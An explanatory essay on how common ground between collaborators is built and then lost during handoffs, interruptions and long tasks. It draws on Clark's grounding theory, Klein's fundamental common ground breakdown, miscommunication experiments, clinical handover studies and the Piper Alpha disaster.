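# How common ground decays and breaks down across handoffs, interruptions and long tasks

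## What common ground is and how partners build it

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people doing something together share, and that each thinks the others share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced it as a feature of everyday conversation in 1978, drawing on earlier work about coordination by the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis, as Herbert Clark recounts in *Common Ground* (2025). Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, made it the center of a general account of how people act together, and researchers on teamwork have since applied that account to operating rooms, air traffic control and army command posts. Common ground decays when the situation changes, when unfinished work passes to someone new, when a task is interrupted, and when partners work where they can't see each other.

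A short exchange during brain surgery shows how much can depend on common ground. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes two anesthesiologists on an operation to clip a cerebral aneurysm, a weak, bulging spot in a brain artery. During a quiet period before the surgeons exposed the aneurysm, the attending (the senior doctor) left to check on another case. While he was away, the patient's heart rate fell. The resident, a doctor still in training, treated the drop and paged him. The treatment overshot, so the heart was beating too fast by the time the attending returned. He looked at the monitors on his way in and said, "Nice and tachycardic," meaning that the heart rate was fast. The resident answered that this was better than "nice and bradycardic," or slow.

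An outsider learns almost nothing from this exchange. The attending described what he saw on the screens and, in doing so, invited an explanation. With his last three words, the resident explained that the heart rate had first been too low and that treating it had caused the fast heartbeat. To understand this, the attending had to know that a correction can overshoot, that a fast heart rate is better than a slow one in this operation, and that the resident knew these things too. Neither man mentioned any of this, and they could go straight on to working out why the rate had dropped.

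### What it takes to share a belief

Clark defines common ground as everything that the members of a group know, perceive, believe or assume and also take themselves to have in common. In his example, Ken and Maggy agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. If each merely expects to be there, neither has grounds for counting on the other. Each must also believe that both of them expect to meet, and that both of them believe this. The layers of belief never end, because Ken must believe it, believe that Maggy believes it, believe that Maggy believes that he believes it, and so on. Clark counts 30 propositions in the first four layers alone for two people and more than 11,000 for ten, which nobody could hold in mind.

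His answer, which he takes from Lewis, is that people lean on a *shared basis*, some event or circumstance *b* that does the work of all those layers at once. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if three conditions hold:

- everyone in the group has information that *b* holds;
- *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has that information;
- *b* indicates *p* to everyone.

Ken and Maggy's spoken agreement meets all three conditions. Both were present for it, each could tell that the other was, and they plainly agreed on noon at the museum.

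Without a shared basis, even beliefs that match do so in a sense by accident. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) imagines that he and his son both believe that they mutually expect him home at six. The father believes this because of a note he left, which the son never read. The son believes it because of a note of his own, which the father never got. Their beliefs agree, but neither is justified, because there is no one thing that both of them saw.

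No one can inspect common ground directly. Each partner acts on a private belief about what the two of them share, and these beliefs can differ even when both people feel sure of them. In another of Clark's examples, the father assumes he and his son have been looking at a snail shell, while the son assumes they have been looking at a conch. The error surfaces only later, when the father asks what his son thought of the snail shell and the son asks, "What snail shell?"

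Clark also distinguishes two bases for common ground. *Communal* common ground comes from membership in the same community. Two pediatricians who have never met can each assume the other knows the vocabulary and practices of pediatrics. *Personal* common ground comes from events that particular people have experienced together. The difference matters when work changes hands, because a nurse arriving for the night shift shares a profession with the nurse who is leaving but wasn't there for what happened that afternoon.

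### The three parts of common ground

Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground at any moment in a joint activity into three parts. *Initial common ground* consists of the general knowledge, task conventions, and knowledge of each other's training and habits that the partners bring with them. Some of this is very local, since hospitals, and surgical teams within one hospital, differ slightly in how they carry out the same operation.

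The *public events so far* are the history of the activity. They include irreversible choices, such as a surgeon's incision, and precedents the team has set, such as what a word refers to or who takes the lead. Anyone who joins late has missed these events and needs another way to learn about them. The attending anesthesiologist had missed only a few, and his remark at the door was a way of asking about them.

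The *current state of the activity* is where things stand now, and partners can often see it for themselves. Two chess players can both see the position on the board, much as the two doctors could both look at the monitors in the operating room. A scene that everyone can see also serves as a record of what has happened so far. But it can mislead, because two people may interpret the same scene differently and each assume that the other shares their interpretation.

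Klein and colleagues found some kinds of knowledge especially important for teams: each participant's role, skills and goals; the routines the team can carry out; and each person's "stance," which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. The researchers do not want partners to think identically. Reconciling differences in training and viewpoint takes extra effort but may improve the result.

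### Grounding, and when to stop

Partners add to their common ground through *grounding*, in which they exchange evidence to establish that something has been understood well enough for their purpose. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, start with a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. She asks, "have a car?" He says yeah, and she then answers no. They argue that although he had already uttered his question, he had not succeeded in asking it until her query was resolved. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers something for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the contribution is complete only when the speaker has registered that evidence.

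Partners could keep checking their understanding forever, since it is never perfect. They stop when they meet the *grounding criterion*, the mutual belief that the partner has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. How much evidence people want depends on those purposes. Friends chatting are content with a nod, while two people negotiating a contract will test and rephrase each other's wording at length. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a person taking down a book's identification number repeats "F six two" and gets a yes before moving on.

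Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood. If speakers assumed success whenever no one looked puzzled or asked a question, they would often accept things they had little reason to accept. Positive evidence is commonly an acknowledgment ("uh huh," a nod), a next turn that fits what came before, or continued attention. If every "uh huh" needed its own acknowledgment, no conversation could advance. Fitting next turns and continued attention avoid this regress, because an answer that fits its question shows understanding while moving the conversation forward, and continued attention requires no reply.

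Clark and Brennan's principle of *least collaborative effort* holds that partners try to minimize the total work they do together to build common ground, rather than the speaker's share alone. This is why speakers will offer a rough phrase and let the listener help fix it when composing a perfect one would take longer. The effort needed to show understanding in a particular way also depends on the medium. For example, partners who communicate by letter can't nod to show they understand.

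An experiment with Lego suggests how much it helps speakers to have evidence that they are being understood. In Clark and Krych's (2004) *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, one student, the director, told another, the builder, how to assemble ten small models that only the director could see. Twenty-eight pairs could talk as much as they needed, but for half of them a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. In ten more pairs, the director recorded the instructions and the builder worked from the tape in a later session. Among the pairs who could talk, those with the barrier were much slower, and the builders with tapes made many more errors. The taped pairs were not short of time, since directors could study a model for as long as they liked before speaking and builders could stop and rewind the tape. However, their directors could not see a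 block going to the wrong place or answer a question about it. When directors could see the blocks, they often changed a sentence halfway through because of something the builder had just picked up or pointed at.

The participants were students who did not know each other, working on a toy task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practiced crews. Clark and Krych also raise a possible counterexample to their view, which is that novelists and newspaper reporters get no immediate feedback, yet readers seem to understand them. They suggest that professional writers have learned, through training and experience, to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstanding. Most people who dictate a message or scribble an instruction in the middle of a job have not learned to do this.

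### The joint action ladder

Clark arranges the things that must go right with a message into a ladder of four levels. Klein and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an email from one co-author of a paper to another, saying that their messages have left a lot of confusion and that they need to talk.

The recipient must first *attend* to the email by noticing that it has come. If a virus has knocked out his mail system, he won't notice it, and the sender may go on assuming that he has it. Next he must *perceive* what it contains. If he is in a hurry and has hundreds of new messages, he may open this one to see what it is about and never read the detail. He must then *understand* it. The exchange never names the paper, and the two authors are also planning a workshop and a trip to a meeting, so he has to know from their recent history which matter is so confused. Finally he must *act* on it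 by offering a time for the call, or at least by reporting how far up the ladder he got (for example, that he has the message but cannot open the attachment). Clark and Krych's version of the ladder has a slightly lower top rung, where the recipient has to consider the proposal but may turn it down.

In *Grounding*, another chapter of the same book, Clark (1996) states that success on any rung requires success on all the rungs beneath it. Evidence of success on one rung is therefore also evidence of success on those below. If the co-author replies that he is free all tomorrow afternoon, the sender can tell that the email arrived and that he read it, because he could not have given that answer otherwise. But a person who has only sent an email cannot safely conclude that anyone has read or understood it, since many emails arrive and go unread, and many readers misunderstand them. Klein and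 colleagues call downward inferences usually benign and upward ones very risky.

Acting on a message usually shows that a partner has understood it, but the action is good evidence only if it is the right one. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a Marx Brothers joke in which Chico, told "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," asks where he should meet him. Chico has heard every word and is ready to act, but he has misunderstood the sentence. Similarly, when a partner starts work promptly, the sender can tell that the message was read, but has to look at the work to learn whether it was understood as intended.

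Checking that someone has noticed and understood a message takes effort. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, observed an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed the change, so he did an aide's job and called that person to make sure. No one can do this for every message. Klein and colleagues accept that people must assume many messages have got through in order to get anything done, and must then watch for signs that they assumed too much. The failure they consider most typical, the fundamental common ground breakdown, begins when someone wrongly assumes that another person has noticed and understood something.

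### Keeping it up

For this reason Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of communicating, testing, updating, tailoring and repairing mutual understanding, where Clark's definition describes a stock of shared information. The two fit together well enough. The stock is what partners have at a given moment, and it stays usable only while somebody maintains it. Klein and colleagues distinguish six activities by which teams do so:

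1. *Preparing*: agreeing on the content of the work beforehand and setting up routines for carrying it out.
2. *Sustaining*: putting in clarifications and reminders along the way, sometimes just to be sure, sometimes to give others a chance to challenge an assumption.
3. *Updating*: telling partners what changed while they were out of view or busy with something else.
4. *Monitoring*: watching the other members of the team for signs that common ground is breaking down.
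5. *Detecting anomalies* that point to a possible loss.
6. *Repairing* the loss.

The resident's reply in the operating room was an update. An example of monitoring is a waiting relay runner who watches how tired the incoming runner looks, and may start more slowly than planned to take the baton sooner. The list is a classification based on comparing conversation with relay racing, highway driving and football coaching, and it doesn't measure how much each activity contributes. Each activity takes time and attention away from the task. Klein and colleagues expect the effort to be worthwhile, because partners with good common ground can be brief (a relay runner only has to shout "stick"), while partners who have lost it must spell everything out. People commit to this effort through a *basic compact*, a usually tacit agreement to work together, to relax some of their own short-term goals for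 the joint activity, and to repair common ground when it fails.

### Partners that are software

People now also delegate tasks to *long-running agents*, AI systems that work through many steps, for hours or days, with little human input. Such an agent runs on a language model, a program that generates text and can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. The user's instructions, the messages since then and the results of the agent's own actions all share that limited space. Clark doubts how much common ground people can build with a chatbot, because it has no biography and belongs to no cultural community apart from the speakers of its language. That objection mainly concerns what the machine brings to the start of a conversation. On a task that lasts all day, the public events so far matter at least as much. If an event has left the context window and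 the agent cannot look it up again, the agent can no longer use it, even though the user may still be relying on it.

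## How partners come to hold different pictures without noticing

When one partner relies on something the other doesn't know, a question usually puts things right. The partner who lacks the information notices the gap and asks. Klein and colleagues looked at incidents in which nobody asked, and found one sequence so often that they named it the *fundamental common ground breakdown*. It has four steps:

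1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B does not know it, and does not know that he should.
3. B therefore does not ask.
4. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B knows.

By the end A is more confident than before and just as wrong, although both of them have behaved sensibly given what they believed.

### A talk in Vienna

In the case Klein and colleagues analyze in most detail, Gary had given a presentation in Scotland on decision making, and an attendee asked him to repeat it in Vienna a few months later. Gary had a schedule conflict, so his colleague Dave agreed to go, but Dave had no time to prepare a talk. Gary told him he only had to give the Scotland presentation. At Gary's request, Veronica, a production associate, passed it on to Dave.

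The day before Dave was due to leave, Gary stopped by and found him under pressure because he still had materials to pull together. This puzzled Gary, who checked that Dave had received the presentation. He had, and they went through it slide by slide until Gary asked where the exercise materials were. Dave knew nothing about them. The handouts were in a separate text file, which Veronica had not realized she should send. She took "presentation" to mean the file with the slides, while Gary meant everything he had used in Scotland.

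The joint action ladder has four steps: attend, perceive, understand and act. Veronica noticed the request, took in the words and acted on them, but she misunderstood it. Gary assumed she had understood. He became more confident of this when Dave confirmed that the presentation had arrived, although he could safely conclude only that Dave had a file. Dave had never heard of the handouts, so he couldn't ask for them. He saw big gaps in the talk but assumed he had to fill them himself. Klein and colleagues think Gary could best have prevented the mix-up by telling Veronica what he wanted Dave to be able to do in Vienna.

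### What silence is worth

A is often right to be reassured by B's silence, which is why the mistake is so easy to make. In an invented example, A is 90% sure that B has a certain file. B is expecting the file and would ask for it 95% of the time if it were missing. In 1,000 such cases, B has the file in 900 and says nothing. In the other 100 he lacks it, and he asks in 95 and stays quiet in 5. B is therefore silent in 905 cases and has the file in 900 of them, so after hearing nothing, A can be about 99.4% sure that B has it.

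Now suppose that nobody ever told B the file exists. He still has it in 900 situations out of 1,000, but he stays quiet in all 1,000. A can no longer infer anything from his silence about whether he has the file, so A should remain 90% confident that he does.

Both results come from one formula. If *s* is the chance that B would stay quiet without the file, then after a silence

P(B has the file) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × *s*).

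The chance that B stays silent if the file is missing, *s*, is 0.05 when he knows to expect the file and 1 when he has never heard of it. In the fundamental breakdown, A uses 0.05 where the true value is 1, and so estimates the risk of a missing file at about one in 180 when it is really one in ten. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B would know to expect the file if he didn't have it, *s* is 0.525, and silence should raise A's confidence that B has the file only to about 94.5%. To choose the right value, A has to judge whether B would know to ask, which is a judgment about what knowledge the two of them share.

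### When the partners do speak

Partners can go wrong in the same way while talking. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which researchers studying how airline pilots make decisions added a leak in one wing's fuel tank to an otherwise standard scenario. Such leaks are unlikely, and the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that if fuel was escaping, that wing would be getting lighter and the plane would handle differently, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew needed another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

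Afterwards the crew watched a videotape of the flight. When the captain and the flight engineer heard that "No," they seemed to think they had found the culprit. The first officer asked someone to rewind the tape. He said the plane had been handling poorly, and he had been so busy keeping it straight and level that he lost track of the others' discussion. He assumed they knew about the leak. He had answered honestly that he was having no trouble, because he was managing to keep the plane level.

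The captain assumed that the first officer had followed the discussion and would recognize a question about the balance of the wings. The first officer assumed that the others already knew about the leak, so he saw no reason to mention that the plane was handling badly. Each was in A's position toward the other. The first officer had noticed, heard and answered the question, and the captain wrongly took the answer to mean that he had understood it. The failure began lower on the ladder, when the first officer stopped attending to the conversation he needed to understand the question. His "No" did more damage than silence would have, because the captain took it as evidence that the gauge was faulty.

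On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, three parties lost track of one another. After takeoff, the airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms on the planned route. He arranged a detour with the captain, told him why and got approval from air traffic control. He then turned to the roughly 30 other aircraft he was responsible for. When the plane passed to a second air traffic control center, controllers there rejected the detour and put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that they knew about the storms. The original route left the plane stuck south of the storm line, circling and waiting for a break. As fuel ran low, the crew decided to fly through the weather to Miami, which had the only usable airfield in the area.

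The captain wrongly believed that the second center had full information about the weather. Its controller had incomplete data for that region and was concentrating on north-south routes along Florida's east coast. The controller must have noticed and read the detour to reject it, so the captain's mistake was again at the rung of understanding. The dispatcher's mistake was at the top rung, because he assumed that the crew would fly the detour everyone had agreed to. He was the person best placed to explain the reason for the detour, but he had no cause to speak up because he did not know that anyone had reopened the question.

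### How the gap grows

Klein and colleagues distinguish the fundamental breakdown from a simple lack of shared understanding. In a fundamental breakdown, one partner, A, has a false belief about what the other, B, knows, and interprets whatever B says or does next in light of that belief. When B does something odd, A explains it in a way that preserves the belief, and that explanation is usually wrong too. The captain could have inferred from the second center's rejection of the detour that its controller did not know about the storms. Someone who assumed that the controller knew would have inferred instead that the original route was safe.

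This can happen even if A isn't stubborn, because A can reason correctly from a bad starting estimate. In the invented file example, suppose B makes a remark that is five times as likely from someone who lacks the file as from someone who has it. If A was still 90% sure that B has the file, the remark should lower that to about 64%, which is doubtful enough to justify a phone call. But if B's silence had already raised A's confidence to 99.4%, A will still be about 97% sure after the same remark, and will probably attribute it to something else.

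Eventually A meets a *coordination surprise*, an event A can't explain away because it makes no sense given what A believed about the other partner. Klein and colleagues admit that the usual first reaction is "Is he stupid, or crazy?" Gary's surprise was mild. Dave was overworked when Gary thought he should have almost nothing to do, and Gary asked to see the slides instead of deciding that Dave was disorganized. Gary also had a day to spare. Klein and colleagues write that people too often discover the divergence only after an accident or a failure.

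### Why A believes it in the first place

The sequence starts with A's belief that B knows, and laboratory experiments suggest that people form such beliefs too easily. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked speakers to say ambiguous sentences in a way that conveyed one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun," for example, either Angela or the man may have the gun. The study used 40 pairs of speakers and listeners and 16 sentences, according to Schonwlad's University of Chicago news report, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. The speakers knew beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous. They thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, according to *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this research, but listeners chose the intended meaning 61% of the time.

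Speakers mostly erred by thinking they had been understood when they had not. They believed they had succeeded 46% of the time when listeners misunderstood, but believed they had failed only 12% of the time when listeners understood. (Schonwlad describes the 46% as the share of supposed successes that were really failures, but the totals put that share at about a quarter.) Listeners were no better judges, since they felt as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

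One explanation is that speakers cannot set aside what they know. A speaker who means that the man has the gun "hears" a helpful pause in the sentence that the listener does not. Keysar and Henly tested this by playing the recordings to people who knew the intended meaning but took no part in the exchange. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood, so knowing the intended meaning cannot be the whole explanation. Keysar suspects an illusion of control, like that of lottery players who think they have a better chance when they pick their own numbers. One finding that supports this is that speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity lay in a single word such as "letter," where intonation could hardly help.

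*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people understood each other with how well they thought they had. In 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, seated back to back, one person said a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four listed meanings, among them suspicion of infidelity and annoyance at someone half an hour late. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Speakers estimated 70%, and listeners estimated 85%. Both partners believed a phrase had got across 61% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases (48%) they were wrong, though neither had any reason to ask a question. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, so a feeling of doubt would also have been little use as a warning.

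The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese and read the phrases and possible meanings in English. The Americans were right 35% of the time and thought they were right 65% of the time.

Email removes tone of voice as well. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) found in five experiments that people overestimate how well they communicate by email, especially when conveying emotion or tone. The writer of a sarcastic message "hears" the sarcasm, but the reader has only the words. As Lau and colleagues point out, readers also overrated their own understanding, though they have no private knowledge of what the writer meant.

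Familiarity can make the problem worse. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) compared friends and spouses with strangers. People following directions were more likely to look at and reach for an object that the person giving them couldn't see when that person was a friend rather than a stranger. In two further experiments, speakers using ambiguous phrases overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning, and did so more with a friend or spouse than with strangers. Savitsky and colleagues argue that people keep track of how a stranger's perspective differs from their own because they know they must.

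Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, found something similar with languages. Listeners overestimated their grasp of a speaker's intention more when the language was closer to their own. Italian speakers who knew no Spanish overestimated more with Spanish than with a Chinese dialect, while Mandarin speakers overestimated more with the dialect. By analogy, two colleagues who share most of a vocabulary may be more likely to miss that they use a word like "presentation" differently than two who know they have little in common.

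These results don't show how often people at work misunderstand each other, because the researchers chose ambiguous sentences and, in Lau and colleagues' procedure, listeners could not ask questions. Lau and colleagues apply their results directly to one-way messages such as emails, notes and voicemails, but only tentatively to conversation. They do mention that hospital interns also misjudged how well they had communicated when handing over patients face to face. Feedback can also mislead. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok who booked a ticket by phone and spelled his surname for the travel agent. She took the last two letters for "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

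### Other ways to lose common ground

The fundamental breakdown is the result of one of six causes that Klein and colleagues give for teams losing common ground:

- The members lack experience of working together.
- They have access to different data.
- They do not know the reasons behind the leader's directives.
- They are unaware of differences in stance, such as a colleague's heavier workload or competing priorities.
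- They unexpectedly lose communications, or lack the skill to repair the loss.
- They fail to monitor whether others have confirmed messages, and become confused about who knows what.

The causes overlap. On the Miami flight, the captain and the second controller had different data, and the dispatcher had 30 other planes to think about. Klein and colleagues say that confusion over who knows what is frequent, but they give no counts, so their list does not show which cause matters most. The first cause, lack of experience working together, also does not fit entirely with Savitsky and colleagues' experiments. Partners who have worked together share more common ground, but they may also be less inclined to check it.

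Klein and colleagues claim that some breakdowns in common ground are inevitable, whatever procedures or documentation a team uses. Partners build common ground by talking or by marking things where both can see them, but they also lose it, because each keeps receiving different information and interpreting it differently. In the incidents they studied, teams were always losing common ground and repairing it. Klein and colleagues therefore advise teams to look for early signs of trouble rather than try to write down every assumption. Their evidence, a collection of incidents, cannot establish that breakdowns are inevitable. The claim is also modest, since a procedure could prevent nine breakdowns in ten without contradicting it.

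Sometimes B fails to learn that A has quit. Under the basic compact, partners who want to leave a joint activity must tell the others. If one leaves without saying so, the rest carry on as though the agreement still held. Klein and colleagues treat this as a form of the fundamental breakdown. They borrow an example from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he plans to follow Alice's car. A go-between arranges it, and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed. When she turns down one side street after another, he may decide that she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. Or he may briefly take a wrong turn, and she may conclude that he now knows his way and stop leading him.

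How soon anyone notices a lapse depends on the work. A relay runner who doesn't take the baton has obviously dropped out. On a football team, a lapse between the center and the quarterback is more likely to show than one between the two offensive tackles, because the tackles depend less on each other's actions. On a highway, drivers give no particular sign that they are still following the rules, and other drivers see nothing unusual. Drivers can switch on their emergency blinkers to signal that they are temporarily leaving the compact.

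### Whether anyone can observe common ground

Timothy Koschmann, who studies how people learn and work together, doubts that common ground is a useful concept for analyzing real work. His early doubts were mild. In *Dissecting Common Ground*, Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues (2001) examined how people in a teaching hospital's operating room sorted out what someone was referring to. They found the vocabulary of an earlier model by Clark useful but were unsure how to interpret parts of it. Paul Feltovich, a coauthor of that paper, later coauthored the chapter on the fundamental breakdown.

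Two years later, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) were harsher. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, they had difficulty applying Clark's theory to a recording of abdominal surgery and judged common ground "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism." They could not find it in the talk they studied, and they objected that nobody can observe it directly or indirectly. In *The Trouble with Common Ground*, Koschmann later added that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for the participants as an exchange unfolds, and proposed starting instead from the work of the sociologist Alfred Schütz.

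Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg, in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, reply that the critics treat common ground as purely mental. Partners also coordinate through explicit agreements and features of their surroundings, both of which an observer can see. In their field study, ten groups of three students used tablet computers to hunt for a virtual object on a university campus. Afterwards the researchers replayed the game, asked one player whether he knew what a partner had been doing at a given moment, and checked his answer with the partner.

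The reply only partly works. A recording of Gary's request to Veronica would have contained an explicit agreement and no sign of trouble. But the fundamental breakdown is one person's mistaken belief about another, and researchers can detect that by asking one person about the other and checking the answer, as Nova and colleagues did with their players and Lau and colleagues did with speakers and listeners. Koschmann's objection is stronger against anyone who tries to infer common ground from a transcript. Klein and colleagues' cases have a different weakness, because they depend partly on what people later said they had been thinking. The first officer, for example, gave his account of the fuel leak just after his colleagues had seemed to blame him for the delay.

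## What is lost when work changes hands

Handoffs are an especially good place to study the loss of common ground, because an interviewer can later ask both the person who left and the person who took over what passed between them. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines a handoff as a transfer of information, along with authority and responsibility, in which the receiver can ask questions. Information is what the successor needs to know about the unfinished work. Authority is the right to make decisions about it, and responsibility is the duty to see that it gets done.

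Any one of these can be lost in a handoff even when the others are passed on. *Clinical handover communication at maternity shift changes and women's safety* describes 110 shift changes in three hospitals in Banjul, the Gambia, where staff often passed on responsibility without information. The handovers covered 666 women and left out 179. At five shift changes, staff went home before their replacements arrived, without giving a spoken handover. On the Miami flight described earlier, the second air traffic control center gained authority over the plane's route without learning why the dispatcher had changed it.

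Work can also change hands without the authority to make decisions about it. An emergency doctor may inherit a patient and a full account of the case, while a specialist from another department still decides where the patient goes next. Patient Safety Solutions' *Psst! Pass it on…How a kid's game can mold good handoffs* (2011), a consultant's newsletter, relays advice to state explicitly who makes such decisions and to tell the rest of the staff that the patient has a new doctor. Colleagues often don't know who is responsible. AHRQ cites a study in which only 23% of physicians could correctly name the nurse in charge of their patient, and 42% of nurses could name the physician.

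What the successor lacks depends on the reason for the handoff. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety practices, distinguishes handoffs within a hospital unit from handoffs between units. Within a unit, handoffs happen at scheduled times, whether or not the patient's condition has changed. The incoming nurse already knows the ward's routines, so she mainly lacks knowledge of what happened during the last shift. Between units, a change in the patient's condition usually triggers the handoff, and an entirely new team takes over with a different kind of care. That team doesn't know the recent events and lacks some of the local knowledge needed to interpret them. But a patient who arrives from intensive care obviously needs explaining, while at a routine shift change it may be easier to assume that a colleague already knows, much as friends and spouses overestimated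 how well they had understood each other.

### How much gets through

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed pediatric interns (doctors in their first year of training) at the University of Chicago. Interns finishing a night on call predicted what important information their successors would list having received about each patient, and the reasons behind it. The successors then gave their own lists. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients, and the interns could consult the written handoff while answering.

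For 60% of patients, the outgoing intern failed to convey the most important information but believed they had conveyed it. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items. Both the outgoing and incoming interns still rated their handoffs highly. The conditions were better than in many hospitals, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010). The interns talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, with more experienced doctors supervising.

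The 60% figure may overstate how much information was lost. The successors listed what they thought was important, so an intern could have left out an item that they remembered or had in the written handoff. Some of the failures were probably disagreements about priorities. These can also be dangerous, because an intern who has a fact on paper but doesn't know that it matters may not act on it.

Some kinds of information got across much more often than others. Tasks got across 65% of the time and advice about what to do if something happened 69%, but plain facts about the patient only 38%. One possible reason is that receivers can see what information is for when it comes as an instruction, though Chang and colleagues did not test this.

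The interns' confidence was not unusual. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents watched 38 handoffs between pediatric residents and found failures in half of them, most often a missing plan for what might go wrong. Two thirds of the residents said they were very or fairly confident in the content of their handoffs.

Work often changes hands more than once, so small losses can add up. Two studies tested this with a version of the children's game of telephone. In a 2005 pilot study of nursing handovers, Pothier and colleagues passed information about 12 fictional patients through five consecutive handoffs. In 2007, Bhabra and colleagues ran a similar test with hospital doctors, whom they randomly assigned to different handover methods. They used 20 facts about each of the 12 patients, 240 in all, and counted how many were retained. AHRQ reports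 the results of the first study, and Patient Safety Solutions reports those of the second.

| Method | Pothier and colleagues: range over the five handoffs | Bhabra and colleagues: after five handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Talking only | 0–26% | 2.5% |
| Talking while the receiver takes notes | 31–58% | 85% |
| A printed or typed sheet | 96–100% | 99% |

When the doctors in Bhabra's study handed over by talking alone, they had about six of the 240 facts left at the end. Pothier and colleagues also saw false information enter the chain of handovers, but only when people relied on talking.

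If every handoff preserves the same share *r* of what the previous person knew, the share left after *n* handoffs is *rⁿ*. Bhabra's 2.5% after five handoffs then means that each doctor kept about 48% of what the previous one knew, and the 85% means that each doctor who took notes kept about 97%. Nobody is likely to notice a 3% loss at a single handoff, but over five handoffs it removes 15% of the facts.

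These experiments exaggerate some of the danger. Real successors can examine the patient and read the chart, and many of the lost facts may not have mattered. The two results for note-taking also differ so much that how well notes work must depend heavily on who takes them and how. The printed sheet did well partly because the researchers had made sure it was correct. In real hospitals a sheet also preserves mistakes, and one study that AHRQ cites found errors in 67% of the sheets that doctors used for handoffs, including missing allergies and wrong medications.

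Less is lost in a single real handoff than in the spoken-only simulations, but the amount varies widely. In *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, a pilot study of nursing staff changing shifts during operations, staff left out an average of 17% to 18% of the items they should have covered, though some left out nothing and one left out 76%.

### Piper Alpha

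Many lost facts do no harm, because the successor never needs them or learns them in time. On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, needed a fact that the day shift had not passed on. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the disaster that followed and reported in 1990.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. The crew had shut down pump A for maintenance, and contractors then removed its pressure safety valve for testing. They could not refit the valve before the end of the day, so they covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. This was safe as long as the pump stayed off.

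The night shift should have learned about the missing valve from both the evening handover and the platform's permit system. Nobody mentioned the valve at the handover. The permit system required a signed form for each maintenance job, but the valve and the pump had separate permits, and neither form referred to the other.

At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped and would not restart. The platform risked losing its main power unless the crew got one of the pumps going. The night shift knew pump A was down for maintenance, but the maintenance had not really started, so they prepared to run it again. Nobody standing at the pump could see that the valve was gone. Condensate escaped around the plate and exploded at about 10 p.m., starting a disaster that killed 167 people.

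The night shift had full authority over the pump and responsibility for keeping the platform running. What they knew about pump A was true but gave them no reason to ask about a valve, so they were in the position of partner B in the fundamental common ground breakdown. The men who tried to restart the pump died, so Cullen had to reconstruct what they knew from other evidence. He blamed their ignorance on failures in both the handover and the permit system. The handover accounts only for how the disaster began. So many people died partly because neighboring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire.

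### Whether handoffs harm patients

The best evidence on how dangerous handoffs usually are comes from anesthesia, where hospitals record who was in charge during an operation and what happened to the patient afterwards. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 14 studies covering more than a million patients. All but one of the studies were retrospective, meaning they used existing records. Patients whose anesthesia provider changed during surgery were 1.44 times as likely to die in the hospital or suffer a complication as patients who kept the same one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.69).

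The studies' results varied widely, and an estimated 97.6% of that variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences among the studies rather than chance. Their average therefore doesn't describe any particular hospital well.

The average of 1.44 also seems high for the eight studies it combines. In Zou and colleagues' table of the studies' own results, adjusted for differences between patients, six of the eight lie between 0.89 and 1.12. Even an equally weighted average of the highest figure listed for each study is only about 1.20. Zou and colleagues do not explain the gap, but whatever the cause, 1.44 is a poor guide to what most of the studies found.

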